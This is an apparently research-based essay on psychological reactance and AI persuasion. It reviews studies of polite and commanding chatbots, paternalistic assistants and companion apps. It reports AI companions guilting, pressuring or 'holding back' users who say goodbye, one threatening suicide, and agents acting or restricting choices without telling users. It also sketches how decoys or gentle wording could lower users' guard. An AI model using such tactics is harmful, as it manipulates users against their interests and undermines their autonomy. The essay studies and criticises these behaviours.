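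Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, reviewed the evidence again, covering 52 experiments and 19,528 people. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. Under the usual conversion, if 10 people in 100 would agree to the plain request, about 20 would agree with the phrase added, which matches the popular claim. If 30 would agree to the plain request, about 49 would agree with the phrase added.

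Fillon and colleagues then assessed the studies for risk of bias and rated only seven as low-risk. The average effect in those seven was 0.11, with a 95% interval from –0.18 to 0.40. Starting again from 30 people in 100, that is a rise to about 34, but the true figure could be from about 24 to 47. They also estimated that 6% of all such experiments, including unpublished ones, would find a significant effect, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The criticism comes partly from within this line of research, since co-author Alexandre Pascual ran the 2016 field study with Carpenter.

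The phrase may still work, since seven studies can't rule out a sizeable effect. But the large literature behind it is weak support, and there are two further reasons to doubt it would work for chatbots. The effect was stronger face to face than in other settings. Pascual, Guéguen and colleagues also pointed out in *The Effect of the 'Evoking Freedom' Technique* (2015) that the earlier studies had used requests that demanded very little of the listener. One of the more demanding tests is in *Free to Say No* (2017), where more people made the real but brief sacrifice of lending a stranger their mobile phone when the request came with "feel free to say no".

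Health researchers put a similar line at the end of a message and call it a restoration postscript. In *Psychological Reactance and Promotional Health Messages*, Miller, Lane and colleagues (2007) wrote messages urging young adults to exercise, some in controlling language, and ended some of the messages with a reminder that the decision was the reader's own. After a controlling message, the reminder reduced the perceived threat to freedom. Bessarabova, who studied the postscript in a doctoral dissertation, notes that Miller and colleagues did not test whether it changed attitudes.

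That gap matters because less reactance doesn't always mean more persuasion. In *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process*, Bernard tested forceful and mild messages about exercise and nutrition on 396 people. The forceful messages aroused more reactance but also produced more positive attitudes. Perhaps they sounded more important, and this outweighed the annoyance.

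Miller and colleagues wrote that a postscript could "disguise the overt nature of a persuasive message". The command and its purpose stay the same, but the reader is less likely to see them as pressure.

### Something else to choose, or to reject

Other techniques change the options instead of the wording. In a 1975 experiment that Bessarabova describes, Heilman and Garner asked people to taste vinegar. Some would earn a bonus for each tasting, while others would pay a penalty if they refused. Compliance was lowest among people who faced the penalty and had no say in which vinegar they tasted. When people facing the penalty could pick from four kinds, they complied as often as those who had the same choice and were offered the bonus. The choice was trivial, because every option was vinegar. An assistant that asks whether you would like to share your contacts now or this evening offers the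 same sort of choice.

Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, explain such effects with goal systems theory, which treats any behaviour as a means to a goal. In their account, a behaviour that harms one goal comes to seem especially good at serving another. For example, ice cream seems more enjoyable because it would ruin a diet, and a prohibition can make the forbidden thing more tempting in the same way. The remedy is to offer another way to reach the same goal, which makes the original behaviour seem less necessary.

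In one experiment by Schumpe and colleagues, environmental activists watched a video of a group that blocked a construction site and fought with police. Some of them also saw a video of peaceful protest. Those who saw both thought the violent group less useful to the cause, liked it less and were less inclined to join it. The researchers did not measure reactance, so the experiment shows that an alternative can redirect people, but not that it does so by reducing reactance. A 2015 study by Shen, which Schumpe and Leander also cite, gives better evidence that alternatives reduce reactance. People who read a threatening message about skin cancer felt less reactance when it gave them a choice of sunscreen or protective clothing than when it recommended only one.

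The chatbots in *Polite But Boring?* all offered an alternative as well, but the direct chatbot still provoked reactance. The theory explains this by saying that the alternative has to serve the same goal, and a plate of vegetables doesn't do that for someone who wants a burger as a treat.

A stranger technique relies on the decoy effect and gives people something to reject first. Schumpe, Bélanger and Nisa showed participants a decoy and let them say what they thought of it before showing them the product being promoted. People who had vented about the decoy felt less reactance towards the product and liked it better. They also looked at the advertisement for longer and were more willing to give up payment for a chance to win the product in a raffle. An AI shopping assistant could use the same technique by first suggesting something the user is likely to turn down. The user would feel that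 she had exercised her judgement, and would be less guarded about the product the assistant was meant to promote.

### The two effects of a joke

The evidence that humour makes a demand less threatening is weaker than persuaders might hope. *Two Sides of the Same Quip (2025)* reports an experiment from April 2021 with 190 Americans who were not fully vaccinated against COVID-19. They saw what looked like a Twitter post from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The post either asked readers to "please choose" vaccination or told them that they "MUST" get it. Half of the posts also included a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine.

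The command raised the perceived threat to freedom from 3.09 to 3.97 on a 7-point scale, and the joke did not reduce this effect. Restoration postscripts, by contrast, reduce reactance mainly when the language is forceful, according to the same paper's account of earlier work.

The joke affected reactance in two opposite ways. People who found the post funnier felt less reactance, and through this path the joke lowered reactance by 0.17 on a standardised scale. But with perceived funniness held constant, people who had seen the joke felt 0.33 more reactance. The net increase of about 0.16 could easily be chance with 190 people, so the safest conclusion is that the joke didn't help.

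The researchers suspect that the joke struck some readers as flippant about a serious worry, even when it amused them, though they did not measure this. Their explanation resembles what people wrote about the chatbot with the slips. Some compared it to a sarcastic friend and said it made them want to listen. Others called it snarky or rude, and one person felt so ashamed that they would probably not have eaten at all. A joke or a slip is riskier than plain politeness because it depends on the listener taking it well.

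### Tone and the request itself

Reactance may depend on the tone of a request and not on what is requested. The most dramatic support comes from a 1992 study by Wright and colleagues, which Bessarabova also describes. Women chose between the same two men as possible dates, from photographs and profiles. With no advice, 56% chose candidate A. When the experimenter mentioned casually that she liked him, 86% did. When she said she didn't see "any choice but to choose A", only 14% did. Bessarabova points out that a choice between two options exaggerates the effect, because the only way to resist is to pick the other one.

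Studies like this show that tone matters when the request stays the same, but the request also matters when the tone stays the same, contrary to what the conclusion requires. Cox and colleagues found that the direct style was less persuasive for choices affecting society (2.39) than for personal ones (2.84). It also seemed to cause more anger when the choice affected society, though that difference could be chance. One participant objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not", a complaint about the subject that would also apply to a polite message.

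*Psychological Reactance and Resistance Intention in the Classroom (2013)* found that polite requests from teachers aroused less reactance, especially when teacher and student were close. Whether students thought the request was legitimate also mattered. In *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, people who planned to opt out of organ donation or were undecided felt more threatened and angrier than people who planned to donate in response to campaigns about an opt-out system.

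Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) found that assertive advertisements aroused more reactance in a brand's committed customers than in less committed ones, because committed customers expected to feel guilty if they ignored the message and so felt more pressure to comply. If the same is true of chatbots, the most attached users would resent orders most, and a company would gain the most from softening the orders it gives those users.

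So reactance depends on both the wording and the request, which means gentle wording can't make every request acceptable. But in the organ donation study, the people who felt most threatened were those who didn't want to do what the campaign encouraged, or weren't sure that they did. That makes reactance a poor way to filter out harmful requests, because people may not want a vaccination that would help them and may welcome a loan on easy terms that would ruin them.

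None of these experiments compared a harmful request with a helpful one in the same wording. The chatbot in Cox and colleagues' study gave only good advice, and in the scenarios the person had already decided to follow it. Carpenter and Pascual came closest, by varying whether the requester or a third party would benefit, but neither version of their request was meant to harm the listener. A proper test would cross commanding and gentle wording with requests that do and don't serve the user's interest. Nobody in this literature has measured how much reactance remains when a harmful request is worded gently, so any prediction would be a poor guide.

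### When people notice the technique

One objection is that soft wording may backfire, because people who recognise the technique may resent being handled and resist more than they would a plain command. They would be drawing on persuasion knowledge, which ought to grow as people get used to chatbots.

The best evidence for this concerns warnings. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) report two meta-analyses of studies in which researchers warned people that someone was about to try to influence them. People strengthened their own case and resisted when the topic was important to them and had immediate consequences, or once they had received the appeal. On topics that mattered less to them, the warning alone moved them towards agreement before the appeal arrived. A warning therefore helps most when people already care about the topic, and much of what an assistant asks for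 in a day concerns things they don't already care about.

A warning can even help the persuader. In the decoy experiments, some participants learned in advance that the material was meant to persuade them. They felt more reactance and directed more of it at the decoy, and this made them more willing to buy the real product.

In the studies of warnings, a researcher also points out the attempt, whereas a chatbot's user has to spot it herself. The feigned slips come closest to testing whether users do. A language model that writes "sorry, what I meant is" on instruction has not misspoken, and people who saw through the act had a reason to feel manipulated. The slips aroused as much reactance as the commands, but they also contained open criticism, which could explain the result even if nobody detected the pretence. And Cox and colleagues cite an experiment with thousands of users in which hesitations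 and filler words made a voice agent more engaging and increased compliance.

Few participants seem to have noticed that the polite chatbot was trying to change what they intended to do, although all three chatbots had the same instruction, to "correct the user's intended behavior". The questions about threat to freedom included whether the message had tried to manipulate or pressure the participant, and the polite chatbot's average of 2.00 means that people mostly disagreed. A handful of participants were suspicious. One said that the polite chatbot told people what it thought they wanted to hear, and others found it patronising. Most described it as considerate or unremarkable.

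"But you are free to refuse" is even harder to expose, because it is true. Someone who recognises the line as a technique learns that the speaker wants her to agree, but she doesn't catch the speaker in a lie.

Users may also agree in advance to be pressured. Cox and colleagues cite research in which people who expected an assertive machine resisted its commands less, and suggest asking new users whether they prefer a blunt coach or a polite assistant. That choice could help someone trying to quit smoking, but it would also give a less scrupulous company permission to pressure its users.

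The prompt that Cox and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o has one blank for the behaviour the chatbot should steer people towards and another for its style. They filled the first with healthy eating, saving water and voting. A company could fill it with renewing a subscription and keep the same instruction to be polite. A system might also pick up polite wording through training, without anyone writing that instruction.

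## Assistants that restrict or act without asking

A user can ignore a chatbot's advice, however it is worded. An assistant with access to the user's shopping basket, calendar or heating can narrow their choices or choose for them without telling them. Reactance starts only when a person notices a threat to their freedom, so such an assistant could take away a good deal of control and still meet less resistance than a chatbot that only gives blunt orders.

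Researchers call a system paternalistic when it limits or steers people's choices for their own good. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* describes two mild forms, soft paternalism and nudging. In soft paternalism, an AI system might check that someone has understood the key points before they decide. Nudging steers people while leaving their options open. Stronger forms remove options or act in the person's place.

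### A budget app and a T-shirt

*Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* reports an online experiment on whether people react to restrictions of different strengths. The 137 participants, divided into five groups, had to buy a T-shirt from a web shop. One group shopped without any AI influence, and a budget app nudged another. The app restricted the other three groups, one reversibly, one irreversibly and one covertly. Participants answered questions straight after shopping, and again after receiving information about AI-supported decisions and how these can become paternalistic.

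The researchers concluded that there is a "reactance deficit", meaning that people may struggle to mount their natural defence against highly paternalistic AI systems. They suspect this happens because AI is opaque, so people don't notice the restrictions.

Brehm's theory predicts little reactance to the covert restriction at first. A deficit in reactance would be more surprising, and more worrying, if people could see the restriction. Repeating the questions helps to show why shoppers stay calm. If they are calm only because they don't know what the app did, their reactance should rise once they find out. If they know and still don't mind, they may have found the restriction useful, or given up on an option they couldn't get back. The comparison is confounded, though, because anyone who has just read about the risks of paternalistic AI can guess which answer the researchers want.

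The study is also small for five groups, with about 27 people in each. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, roughly the difference in anger between people's responses to Cox and colleagues' direct and polite chatbots. Comparing the same person's answers before and after the information is more sensitive.

The word "deficit" also implies that people showed less reactance than they should have, but it isn't obvious how much they should show over a choice as minor as a T-shirt. A group served by a human shop assistant who imposed the same restrictions would have given a useful benchmark, but the experiment had no such group. The study suggests that strong control doesn't automatically produce strong reactance. It doesn't show whether people would stay as calm about a restriction on their medical care or their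 savings.

### Opposition without a felt loss of freedom

People can also oppose an assistant's actions without feeling that it limits them. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 people responded to 23 everyday scenarios in which AI-based assistants took different amounts of initiative. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism and consistently resisted fully autonomous action, but they did not always see that action as reducing their own autonomy.

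Reactance can't easily explain resistance from people who perceived no loss of freedom. They may have worried about mistakes, their data or who would take the blame, or disliked an unfamiliar arrangement. Some may also have felt a threat but wouldn't have called it a loss of autonomy.

How long the resistance would last depends on which of these explanations is right. Worry about mistakes should shrink as assistants make fewer of them, and unease about an unfamiliar arrangement should shrink with use. If most of the opposition to autonomous action comes from these two sources, better products could remove it without giving users any more control.

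People don't seem to want to do everything themselves either. Mihale-Wilson's *From Whether to How Much* (2025) reports that 272 people who considered 23 everyday scenarios most often chose to delegate part of a task rather than all or none of it. Both studies rely on what people say about scenarios, and people may object less to an autonomous assistant after using one.

In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) had people use a working agent. They analyzed data from 462 employed adults in Germany, who each played an employee requesting a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. A chatbot built on a language model collected the details. One version filed the request as soon as it had enough information, and the other first listed the details and waited for approval.

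People who used the automatic version did not differ significantly from the other group in how much autonomy or trust they reported, or in how transparent, useful or easy to use they found the chatbot. The groups differed only when the researchers combined all five ratings, and that difference was small and barely significant. With about 230 people per group, the comparison would probably have detected a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in any one rating, so the confirmation step seems to have mattered little.

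This is weaker evidence than it first appears that people don't mind an agent acting on its own. The participants' task was to get the request filed, and the chatbot filed it. Skipping the confirmation removed a chance to check the details, but it didn't remove any option that participants wanted. A fairer test of reactance would have the agent book an earlier train than the user preferred, or pick a cheaper hotel to please the employer. Hennekeuser and colleagues also measured perceived autonomy rather than reactance itself.

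### Thermostats, with and without a reason

Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023) built this kind of conflict into their study, *Don’t touch that dial*. They asked 500 people in the United States for the highest and lowest temperatures they normally set on a cold winter day. The participants then imagined that their utility company had given them a smart thermostat called SEM, chose whether it should prioritise comfort or saving energy, and read a notification about a temperature change.

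The notification varied in three ways. It used the word "might", "has", "will" or "must". The new temperature was either in the middle of the person's own range or two degrees below her stated minimum. And half of the participants also read a line about the weather, which gave the outside temperature, humidity and wind speed. On scales from 1 to 5, the four wordings produced these averages:

| Word in the notification | Perceived threat to freedom | Anger |
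|---|---|---|
| Might | 2.21 | 1.37 |
| Has | 2.46 | 1.50 |
| Will | 2.63 | 1.64 |
| Must | 3.03 | 2.00 |

"Must" made people feel significantly more threatened and angry than any of the other three words, whose differences from one another could be due to chance. So people who read that the thermostat had already changed the temperature were less angry than people who read that it must change. The researchers had expected a mild response to "has", because earlier work suggests that reactance may fade quickly, or never start, once a freedom is clearly gone. If this holds for real devices, a company could avoid more complaints by having a device act first and tell the user afterwards than by having it issue a command. But participants could still reject the new temperature in every version, so "has" did not describe a permanent loss of freedom.

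The wording had no detectable effect on whether people said they would accept the change. Heatherly and colleagues count their first hypothesis as supported, although it predicted both more reactance and less acceptance. With about 125 people per wording, they could have missed a difference in acceptance smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. By contrast, perceived threat differed by almost a full standard deviation between "must" and "might".

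The temperature itself did affect acceptance. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their likelihood of accepting a temperature within their range at about 3.7, whether or not they read the weather report. For a temperature below their range, the average was 2.82 without the weather report and 3.46 with it, so the report reversed about three-quarters of the drop. It also reduced anger, from 1.77 to 1.49 across all versions.

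This result is encouraging when the explanation is honest, because people who understand why the heating has gone down may have good reason to accept it. But the weather message hardly counts as an explanation. It listed a temperature of 50°F outside, 45% humidity and a light wind, with no reason why the living room should be colder than the user likes. If that is enough, a system could get people to accept a change that benefits someone else by adding any fact that looks relevant.

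A statistical analysis suggested that lower reactance accounted for the effect of the weather report on acceptance. Of the three measures in that analysis, perceived threat to freedom was the weakest, and the strongest was a single question about how negative people's thoughts about the thermostat were. People who simply thought the thermostat was badly designed would also have scored high on that question. *Beyond Standard Defaults* similarly argues that a preselected green product sells better when it comes with a reason, because the reason reduces reactance.

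Explanations don't always have this effect. Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, showed 328 people videos of someone using eight fictional applications. Half of the participants saw versions that explained the application's choices. Half also saw a brain-like icon and text that drew attention to the AI.

Averaged over the eight applications, neither explanations nor AI cues changed reactance detectably. Together they accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in reactance, and adding the application to the analysis raised this to about 7%. On a scale from 1 to 5, reactance was lowest for a fitness coach (2.57) and car navigation (2.58), and highest for online shopping (3.03) and a social media feed (3.11). Participants complained that the social media feed was invasive and restricted users to certain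 topics, while one said that computing routes is best left to algorithms.

Explanations lowered reactance to the navigation system by about 0.36 points but raised it by about 0.26 for automatic climate control, the closest counterpart to Heatherly and colleagues' thermostat. Sankaran and colleagues suggest that people value an explanation most when a recommendation affects what they do next. That fits the navigation result, but the researchers also list the thermostat as having immediate effects, so their suggestion doesn't explain why explanations raised reactance to climate control.

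Differences between the studies may help explain their results. Heatherly and colleagues' participants imagined their own home and their own preferred temperature, and the weather report increased acceptance only when the device went against that preference. Sankaran and colleagues' participants watched a stranger and rated how that user might feel, with items such as "Users might become angry when the system restricted their freedom of choice." They also rated whether the system might irritate users by pointing out the obvious, and an unnecessary explanation could raise that score without making anyone feel less free.

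Participants gave climate control the second-lowest rating for autonomy, yet its reactance rating was the third-lowest. One participant noted that the thermostat did not let users apply their own preferences. Another liked it, saying that most people don't know how to set the temperature properly. Sankaran and colleagues infer that people may tolerate a loss of control when they are unsure what the right decision is. This fits Rosenberg and Siegel's finding about people who feel uncertain.

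### When autonomy is also convenient

Personalisation can offset reactance without removing it. In *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people about AI applications they already used. People who saw their applications as more autonomous also reported more threat to their freedom and more reactance. But they also found the applications more personalised, which cancelled out the negative effect of reactance on their attitudes.

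This result is probably familiar to anyone who uses a music or video app. A user can be annoyed that the app decides what plays next and still like what it plays. A questionnaire that asked only whether she likes the app would miss her annoyance, and one that measured only reactance would wrongly suggest that she is close to giving the app up.

Oh and colleagues measured attitudes at one point in time, so the survey can't establish that autonomy causes either response. It also sampled only current users, and people who found an application unbearable have often stopped using it. The survey may therefore understate how often reactance outweighs a favourable attitude. It does show that the two can coexist among people who keep using an application.

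As perceived AI autonomy increased, perceived threat rose more among people with a stronger sense of agency, meaning that they felt in charge. These users would be the most likely to object. A system that gradually got people used to having less say might weaken their sense of agency, making them less sensitive to further losses of control, though a one-time survey can't test that.

### A threat to self-esteem

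Unrequested help can also provoke resistance by suggesting that the person can't manage alone. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) calls this self-threat and measures it with items such as "This helper makes me question my competence." Self-threat differs from reactance, which concerns what a person is free to do, but either can make someone turn down an assistant.

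In Harari and Amir's first experiment, 761 working adults in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client and either asking for help or receiving it unasked, from ChatGPT or from a colleague called Taylor. People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help from both. The difference was much larger for Taylor (2.83 compared with 1.83) than for ChatGPT (2.70 compared with 2.37), mainly because people found it more threatening to ask ChatGPT for help than to ask a colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that help is easier to accept from colleagues because colleagues exchange favours, which people don't do with an AI.

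The second experiment is more useful for separating threats to self-esteem from threats to freedom. Its 571 participants imagined an AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one version they asked it for help, in another it offered help and waited for permission, and in a third it said "I took the liberty of helping you with this" and attached a finished draft. Self-threat averaged 2.47 when people had asked, 2.93 when the AI offered and 2.84 when it had already done the work. The difference between offering and acting could easily be due to chance.

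Asking permission leaves the decision with people, so it should have helped if they were mainly defending their freedom. It should have made little difference if they were defending their self-esteem, because the offer itself implies that they need help. The results fit the self-esteem explanation better. However, the test posed little threat to freedom, because anyone can ignore an attached draft. People might well have minded not being asked if the add-on had sent its draft to the client. Harari and Amir did not measure perceived threat to freedom, so they can't rule out that some participants felt both threats.

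In both experiments, people who felt more self-threat were less willing to accept the help or use the AI again. Participants were reporting what they would do in an imaginary situation, and the effects were modest. In the second experiment, willingness to accept help was lower by about a third of a standard deviation after an offer and by about a quarter after an unrequested draft.

Giving people a real choice or a way to undo an action addresses a threat to freedom. For self-threat, Harari and Amir propose gentler remedies, such as praising the user's work first or presenting the AI's contribution as "some ideas to build on your draft". These may spare users an unnecessary insult, but they don't give users more control over what the assistant does. An assistant that praised its users before acting without permission could face much less resistance without giving up any control.

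### Visible and hidden control

There is good evidence that people dislike control they can see. *Designing to Support Autonomy and Reduce Psychological Reactance in Digital Self-Control Tools* (Lukoff, Lyngs and Alberts, 2022) describes apps that lock users out of distracting programs during working hours. These apps often trigger reactance, and users try to get round them, even though the apps are meant to help people limit their own distractions. Mihale-Wilson's participants also consistently resisted giving an assistant full autonomy, though the reason is unclear. The word "must" annoyed people even when it came from an imaginary thermostat.

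But people dislike such assistants more reliably than they refuse them. Commanding wording barely affected acceptance of the thermostat's change, and Oh and colleagues' survey suggests that people can resent an application's autonomy without thinking worse of the application overall. Resistance may also fade after a restriction takes effect. According to Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), many people stop resisting measures such as smoking bans and new speed limits soon after they come into force. Those rules are public and apply to everyone, so the comparison with a private assistant is loose, but it gives some reason to expect that people would get used to an irreversible restriction.

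The opposite view, that people don't resist the most controlling designs, is most convincing when the control is hidden. Brehm's theory supports this even without the budget app experiment. It is less certain that people accept strong control when it is convenient, because Hennekeuser and colleagues' chatbot automated only a step its users wanted, and the survey of current users excludes those who left. A better experiment would have an agent spend participants' real money in a way that served the seller, tell only half of them, and count how many reversed the purchase.

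Current evidence suggests that the amount of control a system takes is a poor predictor of how much reactance people will show. How visible that control is, what the outcome is and how important the choice is all seem to matter more. This makes reactance a seriously flawed safeguard, because developers have considerable influence over what users see.

An agent's actions can be hidden from the user without anyone intending it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures that become more likely as agents work through more steps without input from the user. An agent may do more than the user thought she had delegated, or carry a mistaken belief into later steps, while she has fewer chances to intervene. In one of the paper's examples, an Alexa voice assistant in Portland recorded a woman's private conversation and sent it to her husband's employee without anyone noticing at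 the time. In another, Lovable's software-building agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault affected more than 170 apps. Someone who discovers such a failure may be angry enough to unplug the device or change supplier, but too late to stop the recording from being sent.

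## Companion chatbots that ask people not to leave

Companion chatbots are apps such as Replika and Character.ai that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers profit when conversations run longer. When a user says she wants to leave, some of these chatbots ask her to stay. Unlike an agent's hidden actions, this request is visible to the user. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond to a goodbye. Some responses made people angry, and angrier people sent more messages.

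### How apps answer a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the window. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. In very long conversations, the share was more than half. An app can use a goodbye to detect when its user is about to leave.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app by hand. Across five apps, 37% of replies used a manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, was manipulative.

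About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user for an answer (20%), hinted at something they would miss (16%) or described physically holding them back (13%). Three percent ignored the goodbye.

These replies came after only four exchanges, so they don't require a long relationship. The audit can't establish what causes them, though. Character.ai, for example, hosts millions of user-made characters, and a possessive reply could come from the character's description, the model's training or a company's instructions. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without asking them to stay.

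### How much longer people stayed

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. The software then told participants that the required time was over and had them send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five appeals modelled on those in the audit. Participants could end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes. They didn't know beforehand that they would earn a small bonus for extra minutes, so the money can't explain why they stayed.

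The table shows averages. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something to miss | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
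| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The mildest, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," was also the most effective. People who got this hint sent about sixteen times as many messages as people who got the neutral farewell, but the ratio is large because the neutral group sent almost none. The hint added 82 seconds and fewer than four messages to conversations with Jessie.

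Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the hint with a neutral farewell after five or fifteen minutes of chat. The hint was as effective at keeping people in the chat after five minutes as after fifteen. It raised curiosity but not enjoyment, so greater enjoyment doesn't seem to be why people stayed.

The effect could be larger or smaller on a real app. Participants said goodbye because the experiment required it, and someone with a bus to catch would have more reason to leave. But participants had chatted with Jessie for at most 15 minutes, and someone attached to a companion might find its requests to stay harder to refuse. The experiments also tested only one goodbye per person, while users of a real app might learn over many goodbyes that the "one more thing" is never worth hearing.

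### Replying in protest

After the main experiment, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when Jessie answered their goodbye. The researchers then tested which feelings could statistically account for the longer conversations. Guilt and enjoyment accounted for none of the increase. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after each of the five appeals, but for none of the extra time.

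De Freitas and colleagues attribute the anger to reactance. The quickest way for users to restore their freedom to leave is to close the app, but they can also assert that freedom in words. One participant told Jessie, "You can't stop me". A defiant message like this gives the chatbot another chance to respond. Of the people who replied to an appeal, 75% repeated that they were leaving.

The evidence that this anger was reactance is incomplete. The questions covered anger but not whether participants felt their freedom was threatened, so some may have been angry because they found Jessie creepy or needy. Participants also rated their feelings after the conversation had ended, so the anger may have been a result of arguing with Jessie rather than the cause.

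Participants were also polite more often than they protested. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after an appeal and classed 43% of participants as polite, 31% as curious and 15% as negative. Even when Jessie claimed to grab them by the arm, more people replied politely (44%) than negatively (33%), and one offered to come back after eight that evening. Politeness probably kept more people talking than reactance did, although the statistical analysis didn't include it. This is consistent with the idea that people automatically apply their social habits to computers.

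Other evidence suggests that people rarely confront a chatbot about its manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) classifies 1,927 messages that people sent to a manipulative AI during a test of an interface for exposing its tactics. Fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives, and only eight ordered it to stop manipulating.

An angry reply to Jessie took participants a few seconds, but on a commercial app it can cost money. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion would respond angrily and block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay. Another woman told her companion to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised but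 then started again. Interviews with 16 volunteers can't show how common such experiences are, but they do show that a user can object clearly and repeatedly without changing what the system does.

### Leaving for good

Some of the appeals also made people who read about the fictional app more inclined to quit it. Physical restraint raised the intention to quit by 28 points compared with a neutral farewell, and "I need you" raised it by 24. Both also made people more likely to say that they would warn others and that the company deserved to be sued. The hint at something to miss had no detectable effect on any of these measures, and "You're leaving already?" had no detectable effect on the intention to quit.

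Whether users later quit a chatbot is a better measure of protection than the length of one conversation. A user who spends a minute complaining to a chatbot and deletes it the next day has lost very little, while one who leaves promptly every evening but returns every morning for a year may have lost a good deal of time and money. Counting messages also fails to distinguish complaints from declarations of love.

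By this better measure, reactance seems to protect people mainly from clumsy manipulation. Half of the manipulative replies in the audit either hinted that the user would miss something or suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Those tactics kept people talking without noticeably increasing their desire to quit. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so a small effect is possible. The neutral reply was also rather cold ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the milder appeals look better.

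However, nobody in these experiments actually quit an app, and Krpan and Dolan's studies showed that intentions do not reliably predict behavior. Chen and Hiniker describe a man who wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but went back because its characters moved and spoke so realistically. A woman who had decided to delete her app reconsidered after the companion's farewell.

People can also leave only after they have been harmed. One participant told a possessive companion that she wanted to end their relationship, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She did end the relationship, which a count of departures would record as a success, but the threat scared her enough that she was afraid to try another companion.

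Recognising a tactic, or persuasion knowledge, is a different defence from reactance and may help people sooner. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses the hint. Yet readers of the fictional exchange rated all five appeals, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. They seem to have noticed something without minding it enough to quit. A summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) says that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to let curiosity keep them in the chat.

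### Rules on companion design

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve American states with laws regulating these apps, three of them in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. The laws mostly require apps to tell users they are talking to an AI, protect minors, respond to crises and not pose as licensed professionals.

De Freitas and colleagues found the effect even though they told participants from the start that Jessie was an AI, so disclosure would not have stopped it. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, makes a similar point to Karpas: nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

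Two newer measures deal with the design itself. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that a New York law signed on 28 October 2026 restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18, including simulated emotions and flattery. The sponsor's memo mentions chatbots that use guilt to keep young people talking. In September the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time.

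Individual tactics are easier to test for than dependency. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, includes instructions for flagging guilt language and cliffhangers, such as withholding information that the assistant could give immediately. A test like this could detect the hint that people resist least. But both new measures focus on minors, while the participants who stayed to talk to Jessie were 42 on average.

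### Protests on behalf of GPT-4o

People can also feel reactance when someone takes a chatbot away. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some people wrote that they had lost a friend. Others objected to losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

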